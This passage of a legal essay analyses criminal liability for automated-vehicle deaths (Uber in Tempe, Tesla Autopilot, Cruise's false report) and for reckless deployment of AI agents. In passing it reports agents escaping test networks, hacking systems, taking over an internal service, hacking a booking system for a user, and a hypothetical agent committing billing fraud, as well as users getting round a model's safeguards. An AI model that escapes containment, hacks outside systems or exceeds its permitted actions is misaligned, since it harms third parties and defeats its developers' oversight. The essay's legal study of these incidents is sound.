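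The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe. It was not law as of 4 December 2026, and the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Without standards for the tests, a company could meet a duty to test by choosing easy ones. Slabe proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, with a defence for companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions. Test records would be part of that defence, so a company that had avoided making any would find it much harder to escape conviction.

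## Deaths involving automated vehicles: who was charged and why

In the two best-known American cases of fatal crashes involving automated vehicles, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat rather than a company. Hacking, fraud and spoofing all require intent or knowledge, but some homicide offences require only criminal negligence. The absence of corporate defendants in these cases therefore suggests that something besides a lack of intent or knowledge protects companies.

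### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

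| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
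| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

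Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision called for hard braking, the software waited a second in case the hazard was a false alarm or the driver took over. If the car could then no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Vasquez therefore got no warning until a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

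The Volvo had emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

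Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

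### What Uber could have foreseen

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. This ranking does not settle causation in criminal law, because the NTSB does not assign legal fault and more than one person can be a legal cause of the same death.

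Uber's best argument on causation would have been that Vasquez's conduct was an unexpected event for which it was not responsible. But between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 of its backup drivers breaking its phone policy, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. A camera recorded every driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

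Inattention was predictable even without those 18 cases. Decades of research on aircraft, ships and industrial plants show that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber relied on Vasquez as the main safeguard in a job in which almost anyone's attention drifts.

The danger to pedestrians was foreseeable too. Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers said they met such people routinely, but Uber had not prepared its software in an equivalent way. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that work.

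Uber had a reason to limit sudden braking, since a car that brakes hard for nonexistent hazards is dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. That doesn't explain why Uber had so few other safeguards. By December 2018 it had solved the radar conflict, stopped delaying emergency braking, changed the software to allow for people crossing mid-road and put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 version of the software would have braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. Such fixes look easier in hindsight than they were, and the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph, but several of the precautions, such as watching the recordings, needed no new technology.

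### Why only Vasquez faced charges

The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

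Polk made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its full report. It was already public that the braking had been disabled, according to Meyer (2019), but much of the evidence about Uber's management did not come out until November. The letter does not show how much of that evidence she had.

Arizona's rule on corporate guilt may explain part of the decision. Under the federal rule of respondeat superior, Uber could have been guilty of a crime that Vasquez committed while doing her job. Arizona's criminal code is narrower and requires, for most felonies, that directors or a high-ranking manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Prosecutors could have argued that managers who knew about the phone use and seldom checked for it were tolerating it, but Uber would have pointed to the nine drivers it had dismissed.

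Charging a manager personally would also have been difficult because responsibility was divided. One group chose the braking limits, another removed the second driver, and supervisors failed to watch the recordings. Each decision is easier to defend if the other safeguards were working, and each group could say it had assumed they were. A jury would have had to find that one person's part in this was a gross departure from reasonable care.

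In September 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour once she completed probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It requires a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide, but no proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore avoided a trial about how much Uber had contributed to the death.

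At sentencing, her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The defence also said that she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that was true, Uber's demands on her were part of the distraction. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted her. No jury had to decide between these accounts.

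### Kevin Aziz Riad and Autopilot

The second case involved Tesla's Autopilot, a product sold to the public. Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when the car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

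Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (Krisher and Dazio, 2022) reports that this was apparently the first American felony case over a fatal crash involving a driver who was using a widely sold driver-assistance system. The prosecutors did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. They could describe the crash without it because the law treated Riad as the driver of an ordinary car. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took the same view, saying that every vehicle on sale "requires the human driver to be in control at all times".

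Aziz Riad faced more than seven years in prison. He pleaded no contest to both counts, with gross negligence, and his sentence included two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. In December 2023, a judge also ordered him to pay more than $23,000 in restitution. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that on the same day, Tesla recalled over two million vehicles to fix the system meant to check that drivers are paying attention.

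A lawyer for one victim's family said the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it confined Autopilot to controlled-access highways. He had an interest in saying so, and a recall in 2023 does not show what Tesla knew in 2019. An earlier NTSB recommendation is better evidence. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida in 2016, killing its driver, the NTSB recommended that six makers of such systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. This would help a prosecutor show that inattentive drivers were a foreseeable danger, but not that Tesla's response was a gross departure from reasonable care, which depends on the engineering and on what other carmakers were doing.

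### The easier defendant

Drivers have specific duties that are easy to understand. Arizona law requires them to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and forbids them to watch television images while driving. Uber's rules for Vasquez were stricter. They banned phones and required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel. At her sentencing, the prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only". A jury can decide whether a driver breached duties like these after watching a few minutes of video.

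No equivalent rule specified how hard Uber's test cars must be able to brake or how many people they must carry. Under the governor's executive order of March 2018, a company testing with someone in the car had to obey existing law but needed no approval of its safety plans. Prosecutors would have had to establish a standard before proving that Uber fell short of it. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) point out in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* that setting a standard involves deciding what was technically possible and how much caution society should demand of a new product. They warn that too strict a standard could hold back machines that would save lives.

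Victims' families have not accepted that only the driver was at fault. Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that the widow of Gilberto Alcazar Lopez blamed both Aziz Riad and Tesla, and thought probation too lenient.

I think Vasquez and Aziz Riad could have expected charges for doing the same things in an ordinary car. Vasquez was trained, had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and was looking away for a third of the trip. Riad went through a red light at 74 mph, and a Tesla engineer testified that nobody had touched the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That is a good question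 about a driver who is watching the road and gets a fifth of a second's warning, but Vasquez missed the seconds before the warning because she was not watching.

The stronger complaint is that the inquiry stopped with the drivers. A driver's guilt does not reduce anyone else's, and in Tempe the evidence against the company was good enough to deserve a reasoned answer. Prosecuting the driver also does little to prevent the next crash if the job makes drivers inattentive. Uber's cameras with real-time alerts probably improved safety more than the threat of prison did.

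### When nobody was negligent

Some criminal lawyers use the term "negligence failures" for crashes in which no human can be held responsible under the usual elements of negligence, such as taking a risk that one should have foreseen. An example would be a car that steers at people in striped shirts because two soundly written pieces of code interact badly.

Whether an engineer can be convicted depends largely on how specific the foreseeable risk has to be. The sensible standard is that the type of accident was foreseeable, such as hitting a pedestrian who crosses mid-road at night. A vague awareness that something may go wrong is too little for a conviction, but almost nobody would be guilty if engineers had to foresee the exact sequence of events.

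Uber trained people for precisely the kind of accident that happened in Tempe, so it was foreseeable and negligence law could in principle cover it. The difficulty was dividing responsibility among many people and finding a legal standard for the company, and neither problem comes from software being unpredictable. Better-supervised systems will produce more of the truly unforeseeable cases, however, because their developers will already have dealt with the foreseeable ones. For self-learning machines, Gless and Whalen-Bridge prefer strict licensing and civil compensation to criminal punishment of people merely for developing and selling them.

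### Cruise and the false report

When a driverless car injures someone, there is no driver to charge. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet, but she survived.

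A negligence case over the dragging would have been hard to prove. Pulling over after a collision is normally the right thing to do, and Cruise did not cause the first impact. A prosecutor would have had to show that someone should have planned for a person trapped under the car and that failing to do so was grossly careless.

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise over what its employees told the regulator, NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part did not play. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, and again left out the dragging. It did not correct the omission in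 a second report ten days after the crash.

Cruise was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 it admitted the offence in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off for three years if the company keeps to its terms. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. NHTSA had separately imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, according to ABC News.

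Respondeat superior applies easily in this case, because employees wrote the report as part of their job, it served the company's interests, and they had a video of what it left out. The case therefore raised none of the problems of attributing software's conduct. Cruise might have been able to contest intent at trial, since employees gave NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. The company gave up that argument when it admitted the charge.

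Prosecutors had already brought a concealment case against a maker of ordinary cars in 2015, when they charged General Motors over a deadly defect that it had failed to disclose to its customers and its regulator. The company forfeited $900 million, according to *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. A lie about a machine is usually easier to prove than criminal carelessness in designing one, but the penalty depends on what the company said afterwards. Cruise would not have faced this charge if it had described the dragging accurately, even though the woman's injuries would have been the same.

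### The British reallocation

The UK has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person at the controls of an authorised car while it drives itself (the "user-in-charge") commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, subject to exceptions. The immunity covers matters such as signalling and lights but not the person's own condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse being drunk. It ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.

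Someone who takes the wheel just before a crash can still have immunity under the Act if the car's earlier driving caused the crash, unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A defendant who claims the immunity has to prove the facts it depends on, which may require data from the manufacturer.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or Aziz Riad. Her car was a prototype and his needed constant supervision, so neither would have qualified as an authorised self-driving car. It would protect someone watching television in a car the government had approved for that use.

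According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer. If nobody needs to be at the controls, a licensed operator must also oversee the car. Being responsible for the driving does not make the company guilty of careless driving when the car drives carelessly. Regulators can suspend a licence or withdraw the car's authorisation, and the Act's criminal offences for companies concern false or withheld safety information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured.

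Offences like these would be well suited to a case like Cruise's report. They also apply before a crash, when a company is seeking approval, which is an improvement on relying on charges for obstructing an investigation. A company that honestly reports its tests and still puts a badly designed car on the road commits none of them, though general offences such as corporate manslaughter remain. Parliament has given the person in the car much clearer protection than American drivers have, but it relies mainly on regulators to discipline the company.

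Most of this is not yet in force. Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it passed on 20 May 2024. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing an unauthorised car as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The government plans to implement the full scheme during 2027, and until it does, a British driver who hands over to the software should not count on the immunity.

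## Reckless deployment as a crime

Under the theory of reckless deployment, the crime is a human decision to build, release or run an agent despite a known and unjustified risk. The agent's state of mind is irrelevant, so prosecutors do not have to argue about whether software can intend anything.

Courts already deal with dangerous animals in this way. In January 2001 two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Marjorie Knoller, who kept the dogs with her husband, had not set them on Whipple. But the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People v. Knoller* (2007) describes about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. The court held that Knoller was guilty of murder if she had known that her conduct endangered human life and had consciously disregarded the danger, a test that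 did not depend on what the dogs intended. It sent the case back, and a trial judge reinstated the jury's murder verdict in 2008.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

Suppose a company plans to run an agent 50,000 times, and its engineers estimate that the agent will break into somebody else's computer in one run out of 10,000. Suppose also that a statute makes it a crime to cause such an intrusion recklessly.

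Recklessness requires that somebody at the company was aware of the risk. An email containing the estimate would be good evidence against its author and any manager who replied to it. An honest belief that the test network had no outside connection would be a defence, even if checking would have taken five minutes. If the engineer who made the estimate never spoke to the manager who approved the runs, prosecutors would again have to combine what different employees knew.

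The risk must also be substantial. The Model Penal Code gives no figure, and the harm need not be likely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a ski resort employee skied too fast, lost control and killed another skier. A lower court dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter because death was not more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court reinstated the charge, holding that a risk can be substantial when the chance of harm is well below 50 per cent. In English law, since *R v G* (2003), people who know of a risk and take it unreasonably are reckless even if the risk is not substantial.

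A smaller risk can count toward recklessness when the possible harm is more serious. A 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting down a hospital's computers is probably large enough, while the same chance of copying a few files may not be. Whether the risk was justified depends on the purpose of the runs and on how much the company would have had to spend to make them safer.

Taking the risk must then be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. To prove a gross deviation, prosecutors could compare the company's conduct with other developers', or show that it overruled its own engineers or ignored its own rules.

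Causation is easier to prove than it looks. Another person's later free choice can break the causal chain between a defendant and a result, but the law has no reason to treat an agent's choice that way when the danger was that the agent would choose badly. The company would have a much stronger argument that the chain was broken if an outsider had taken control of the agent. The harm must also be close to the harm the company knew the agent could cause. If tests had shown only that the agent sometimes filled up a disk, a break-in at a bank would be too different.

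### One run or fifty thousand

If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9999^*n*.

| Runs | Expected intrusions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

A defence lawyer would ask the jury to judge only the run that went wrong, while a prosecutor would ask it to consider the whole programme. The prosecutor's approach usually fits the facts better, because a manager approves the programme once and software then starts each run.

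Assessing the programme as a whole also gives a more sensible answer about precautions. Suppose an average intrusion costs its victim $200,000, and isolating the test network properly would cost $100,000. The expected harm from one run is $20, too little to justify that expense, but the expected harm from the programme is $1 million, which makes a refusal to spend $100,000 hard to excuse. Since the company would pay for the isolation only once, the jury should weigh its cost against the expected harm from all the runs.

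A large number of runs doesn't always strengthen the prosecution's case, because the benefits add up as well as the harms. And if the precaution is having a person watch every run, its cost grows as fast as the expected harm.

The figure of 99.3 per cent also assumes that the runs are independent, which real ones often are not. Suppose the company runs its agents in 50 batches of 1,000. One batch in 1,000 has an internet connection left open by mistake, and one agent in ten in such a batch breaks into something. The average is still one intrusion per 10,000 runs, but the chance of any intrusion during the programme falls to about 4.9 per cent. A batch with an open connection would produce about a hundred intrusions. Anthropic's incidents, which also followed from a connection left open by mistake, resemble this example more than the independent runs in the table. A prosecutor who relied on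 an average rate alone could therefore badly overstate how likely a company had thought an intrusion was.

### Whether near-certainty is knowledge

A manager who has seen the last row of the table seems to be practically certain of an intrusion. Practical certainty is the Code's test for knowledge, and knowledge would make the offence more serious than recklessness would.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons distinguishes individualized knowledge, where someone is almost sure that an act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, where someone is almost sure that a large enough activity will eventually harm somebody. He argues that acting with statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable, as when a contractor takes on a large building project expecting some accident.

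Treating statistical knowledge as ordinary knowledge would produce strange results. A small company might run an agent 50 times when one run in 100 causes an intrusion. The chance of at least one intrusion is about 39 per cent, so the company is at most reckless. A larger company whose agent is a hundred times safer per run would be guilty of the worse offence if it ran the agent often enough to make an intrusion almost certain.

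The victim's identity can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone who puts one poisoned bottle among 10,000 on supermarket shelves doesn't know who will drink it, but everyone would call the death a knowing killing. The poisoner isn't doing something legitimate that accidentally causes a death. An ordinary testing programme is legitimate, so recklessness better describes the decision to start one. Once an employee sees from a log that an agent is inside a particular hospital's server, the employee's knowledge is no longer statistical, and letting the run continue is much closer to knowingly causing the harm.

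### After the first disclosed incidents

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organisation whose agents broke out could plausibly say it had not known this might happen. On this view, a developer that lets its agents break out after several such incidents is "at a minimum knowing".

Recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of the risk in its own setting, and that risk depends on the agent, the network and the permissions. After the summer of 2026, every large developer knew that agents can break out of tests, but this general knowledge is not enough to show recklessness. A developer whose engineers had checked the network and told managers that it was sealed could have read every report about Hugging Face and still believed that its own test was safe.

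*Knoller* supports this reply even though the defendant lost. An appeal court had said that knowing the dogs might seriously injure someone was enough for murder. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that she had to know her conduct endangered life. Thirty earlier incidents involving the same dogs were strong evidence that she knew, whereas the same number involving other people's dogs would have been much weaker evidence.

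News of other companies' incidents is more useful for proving a gross deviation than for proving that a developer was aware of the risk. Once several developers have attributed incidents to their failure to check an internet connection, a careful developer would check its own. One that doesn't may be grossly negligent, but it may not have noticed the danger.

A second escape by the same agent makes a much stronger case for recklessness, although the developer will usually say that it fixed the problem in between. Testing the fix takes a large number of runs. If there are no failures in *n* independent runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 clean runs the limit is six in 1,000, sixty times the original rate of one in 10,000 in the example. Showing even that the rate was no higher than the original would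 take about 30,000 clean runs. A developer that restarted the agent after 500 would need some other reason for confidence, such as a good understanding of the flaw it had fixed.

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, days after its agents had taken over an internal service, which raises the question of whether the restart was reckless. If the people who approved it believed that the fixes were enough, they did not consciously disregard the risk, even if that belief was careless. If they had received a message warning that the agents would probably find another way out, a charge of recklessness would be much more plausible, provided that a criminal offence covered their conduct.

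### The missing offence

Recklessness is a state of mind that is criminal only when a statute attaches it to some act or result. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that "no one could be liable under current law" for some acts by software agents that would be criminal if a person committed them. Whether Weil is right depends on the type of harm.

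If an agent kills someone, prosecutors can charge reckless manslaughter under existing law. If nobody dies, American prosecutors can use reckless endangerment, but the Model Penal Code's version requires conduct that puts another person in danger of death or serious injury. An operator that knowingly risked disabling an emergency room could be guilty. The theft of private code from Hugging Face put nobody in that kind of danger.

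The CFAA is the obvious statute for harm to computers and data, but its offence of reckless damage requires intentional access, as discussed in relation to the 2026 intrusions. The Code's offence of criminal mischief covers reckless damage in some circumstances, but only to tangible property. The Code's little-known offence of causing a catastrophe is wider. It applies to anyone who recklessly causes a disaster by fire, flood, poison gas or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage", and Pennsylvania has a similar statute. A prosecutor might try to use this offence against the operator of an agent that wiped data across a region, but the list of physical disasters suggests that the drafters did not have data loss in mind.

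Reckless deployment is harder to prosecute as fraud. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical hospital whose agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins assigning false billing codes. Federal health care fraud requires that someone acted "knowingly and willfully", so managers who were only reckless in deploying the agent would not be guilty. They could still face a civil claim under the False Claims Act, for which recklessness is enough.

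England has a general offence of reckless criminal damage, but the Criminal Damage Act 1971 excludes changes to a computer's contents unless they impair its physical condition. Canada comes closer to an offence of reckless deployment. Under section 430(1.1) of its Criminal Code, a person who wilfully destroys or alters computer data commits mischief, and the prosecutor need not prove unauthorised access. Section 429 extends "wilfully" to people who know that their act will probably cause the result and are reckless about whether it does. If each intrusion destroyed data, the case could depend on whether the court considered one run or all 50,000, because destruction would be very improbable in any single run but almost certain across the programme. The offence would not cover an agent that only copied files.

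### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to fill part of this gap. Hawley had said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would amend the CFAA and impose criminal and civil liability, with different tests for operators and developers, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

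A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The test for operators is less clear. In 葉's summary, operators are liable if they knowingly have an agent that will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This could mean that the operator must know the damage is coming, which would be hard to prove, or that it need only know of the risk and disregard it, which fits Hawley's phrase "reckless deployment" much better.

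Operators can be ordinary people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. If he had no idea that it might do this, he was not reckless on either reading. He probably would be if he learned how the agent had got him a place and then used it again to get into another full class.

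The test for developers is a negligence test, although Hawley speaks of recklessness, because someone who "should have known" a fact may never have thought about it. Even a developer that knows its agent can hack may not have noticed any danger that it will hack a stranger, since the ability alone doesn't make an attack likely. The knowledge requirement would hardly matter for the leading developers, because they measure their models' hacking ability before release. Almost every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

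In Anthropic's case, staff knew that Claude could hack but thought the test was isolated, so on the published facts they were not reckless about an intrusion. Under the bill, however, prosecutors could argue that checking the connection was a reasonable safeguard, and they might well win.

Congress can punish negligence if it says so clearly. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to read a negligence standard into a threats statute that didn't specify a state of mind. But the Clean Water Act expressly punishes negligent pollution with up to a year in prison, and knowing pollution with up to three. Similar grading would suit harm done by agents, because a developer that overlooked an open connection would face a lighter penalty than one that knew about it and carried on. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, so the distinction matters more.

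Reports differed on whether the bill had been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) said the senators had announced plans to introduce it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

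### The GUARD Act's chatbot offences

Hawley is also the lead sponsor of the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children that contains a purer form of the reckless deployment offence. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported an amended version on 11 May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would create two offences of making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it behaves in a prohibited way. One concerns sexually explicit exchanges with minors, and the other concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or serious violence. The maximum fine for either is $250,000 per offence.

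This wording leaves out "should have known". In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court observed that criminal law generally treats people as reckless only when they disregard a risk they are aware of. A court that followed this approach would acquit a company that had honestly failed to notice what its chatbot was doing.

The committee also narrowed the bill. The original version covered designing and developing a chatbot as well as making it available, and the sexual offence required only that the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Almost any general chatbot poses some risk of that, so a developer could hardly have avoided knowing that theirs did. In the new version, prosecutors must prove something about what the chatbot does.

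An offence of releasing a chatbot that encourages children to self-harm would still need a threshold for how often the chatbot must do so. If one conversation in ten million encouraged a child to self-harm, and children had two million conversations a day, the company could expect a case every five days. In ordinary English, one might say that this chatbot encourages self-harm or that it almost never does. The total fine also depends on how offences are counted. A single $250,000 fine for releasing the chatbot would be trivial for a large company, but if every harmful conversation were a separate offence, 400 of them could bring fines of $100 million.

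Congress could write a similar offence for agents that enter other people's computers, but it would have to drop the words "publicly available". OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so a law limited to public products would not have covered it.

### Vague standards and hindsight

A company can't easily predict which risks a jury will think justified. Legislatures accept similar vagueness in reckless driving laws, but most jurors can judge driving from their own experience, which very few could do for a deployment of 50,000 agents. There is also no agreed limit on how many intrusions a responsible developer may risk.

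Companies' own promises could supply part of the standard of care. Roll Call reported that on 29 September 2026 AI executives signed a White House document recommending "layers of controls and audits", and that President Trump called the document "morally binding". It creates no crime, but a company that signed it and then ran agents without any such controls would struggle to argue that it didn't know what care involved. However, holding companies to their promises could lead them to make vaguer ones.

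Jurors also judge risks more harshly once they know what happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. They told a second group that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

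Jurors who know that an agent broke into a system could judge even a careful developer too harshly. If a developer reduced its agents' intrusion rate from one in 10,000 runs to one in a million, a programme of 50,000 independent runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of causing an intrusion. About one in twenty such developers would therefore face those jurors. An offence of creating the risk, whether or not harm follows, would in principle treat all such developers alike, but prosecutors would seldom hear about the programmes in which nothing went wrong. A risk assessment dated before the runs would probably protect the unlucky developer better, because it would show jurors the figures on which the developer based its decision.

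### Safety tests and open weights

Some tests are deliberately dangerous. A developer can only find out whether an agent can break into a hardened system by letting it try, often with its usual safeguards off. Making it a crime to run agents known to be dangerous could discourage this work, and the results of each test would help prove in the next case that the developer knew of the danger.

The requirement that the risk be unjustified gives honest testers considerable protection, because finding a dangerous ability before release is an excellent reason to run a test. However, it seldom justifies running the test on a network that isn't sealed. The Hawley-Murphy standard has an advantage over a pure recklessness offence, because a developer that can be liable for what it should have known gains much less by avoiding tests.

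The theory of reckless deployment is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A developer that hosts its own model can shut it down, so continuing to run it after a warning can be reckless. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't take them back, so its guilt depends on what it knew on the day of release, not on later reports of harm.

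Users can also remove a model's safeguards. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got around those of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information on cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a user removes the safeguards and directs the model to attack a bank, the developer can argue that the user's free choice caused the harm. This argument is strong when removing the safeguards took real skill, but weaker when the developer knew that anyone could do it in an afternoon.

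More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect. Whether releasing such a model is a justified risk depends partly on who is right, and a jury considering a single break-in is badly placed to decide that. If a court held that safeguards are reasonable only when users can't remove them, the Hawley-Murphy bill could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model that is good at hacking. Congress would do better to decide explicitly in the statute whether to ban such releases.

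## Strict liability and the responsible corporate officer

A charge of reckless deployment fails if nobody at the company was aware of the risk. Strict liability avoids this problem because prosecutors don't have to prove any state of mind for at least one element of the offence. A developer could be guilty even if it honestly believed that its test network was sealed. US courts accept such offences only in limited areas of regulation. In some of those areas, they can also convict a senior manager who neither took part in the violation nor knew about it.

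### Offences without a guilty mind

In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts soon took the same view of selling adulterated milk. *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation think tank, links the spread of these "public welfare offences" to industrialisation, which was thought to cause more harm than civil courts could compensate.

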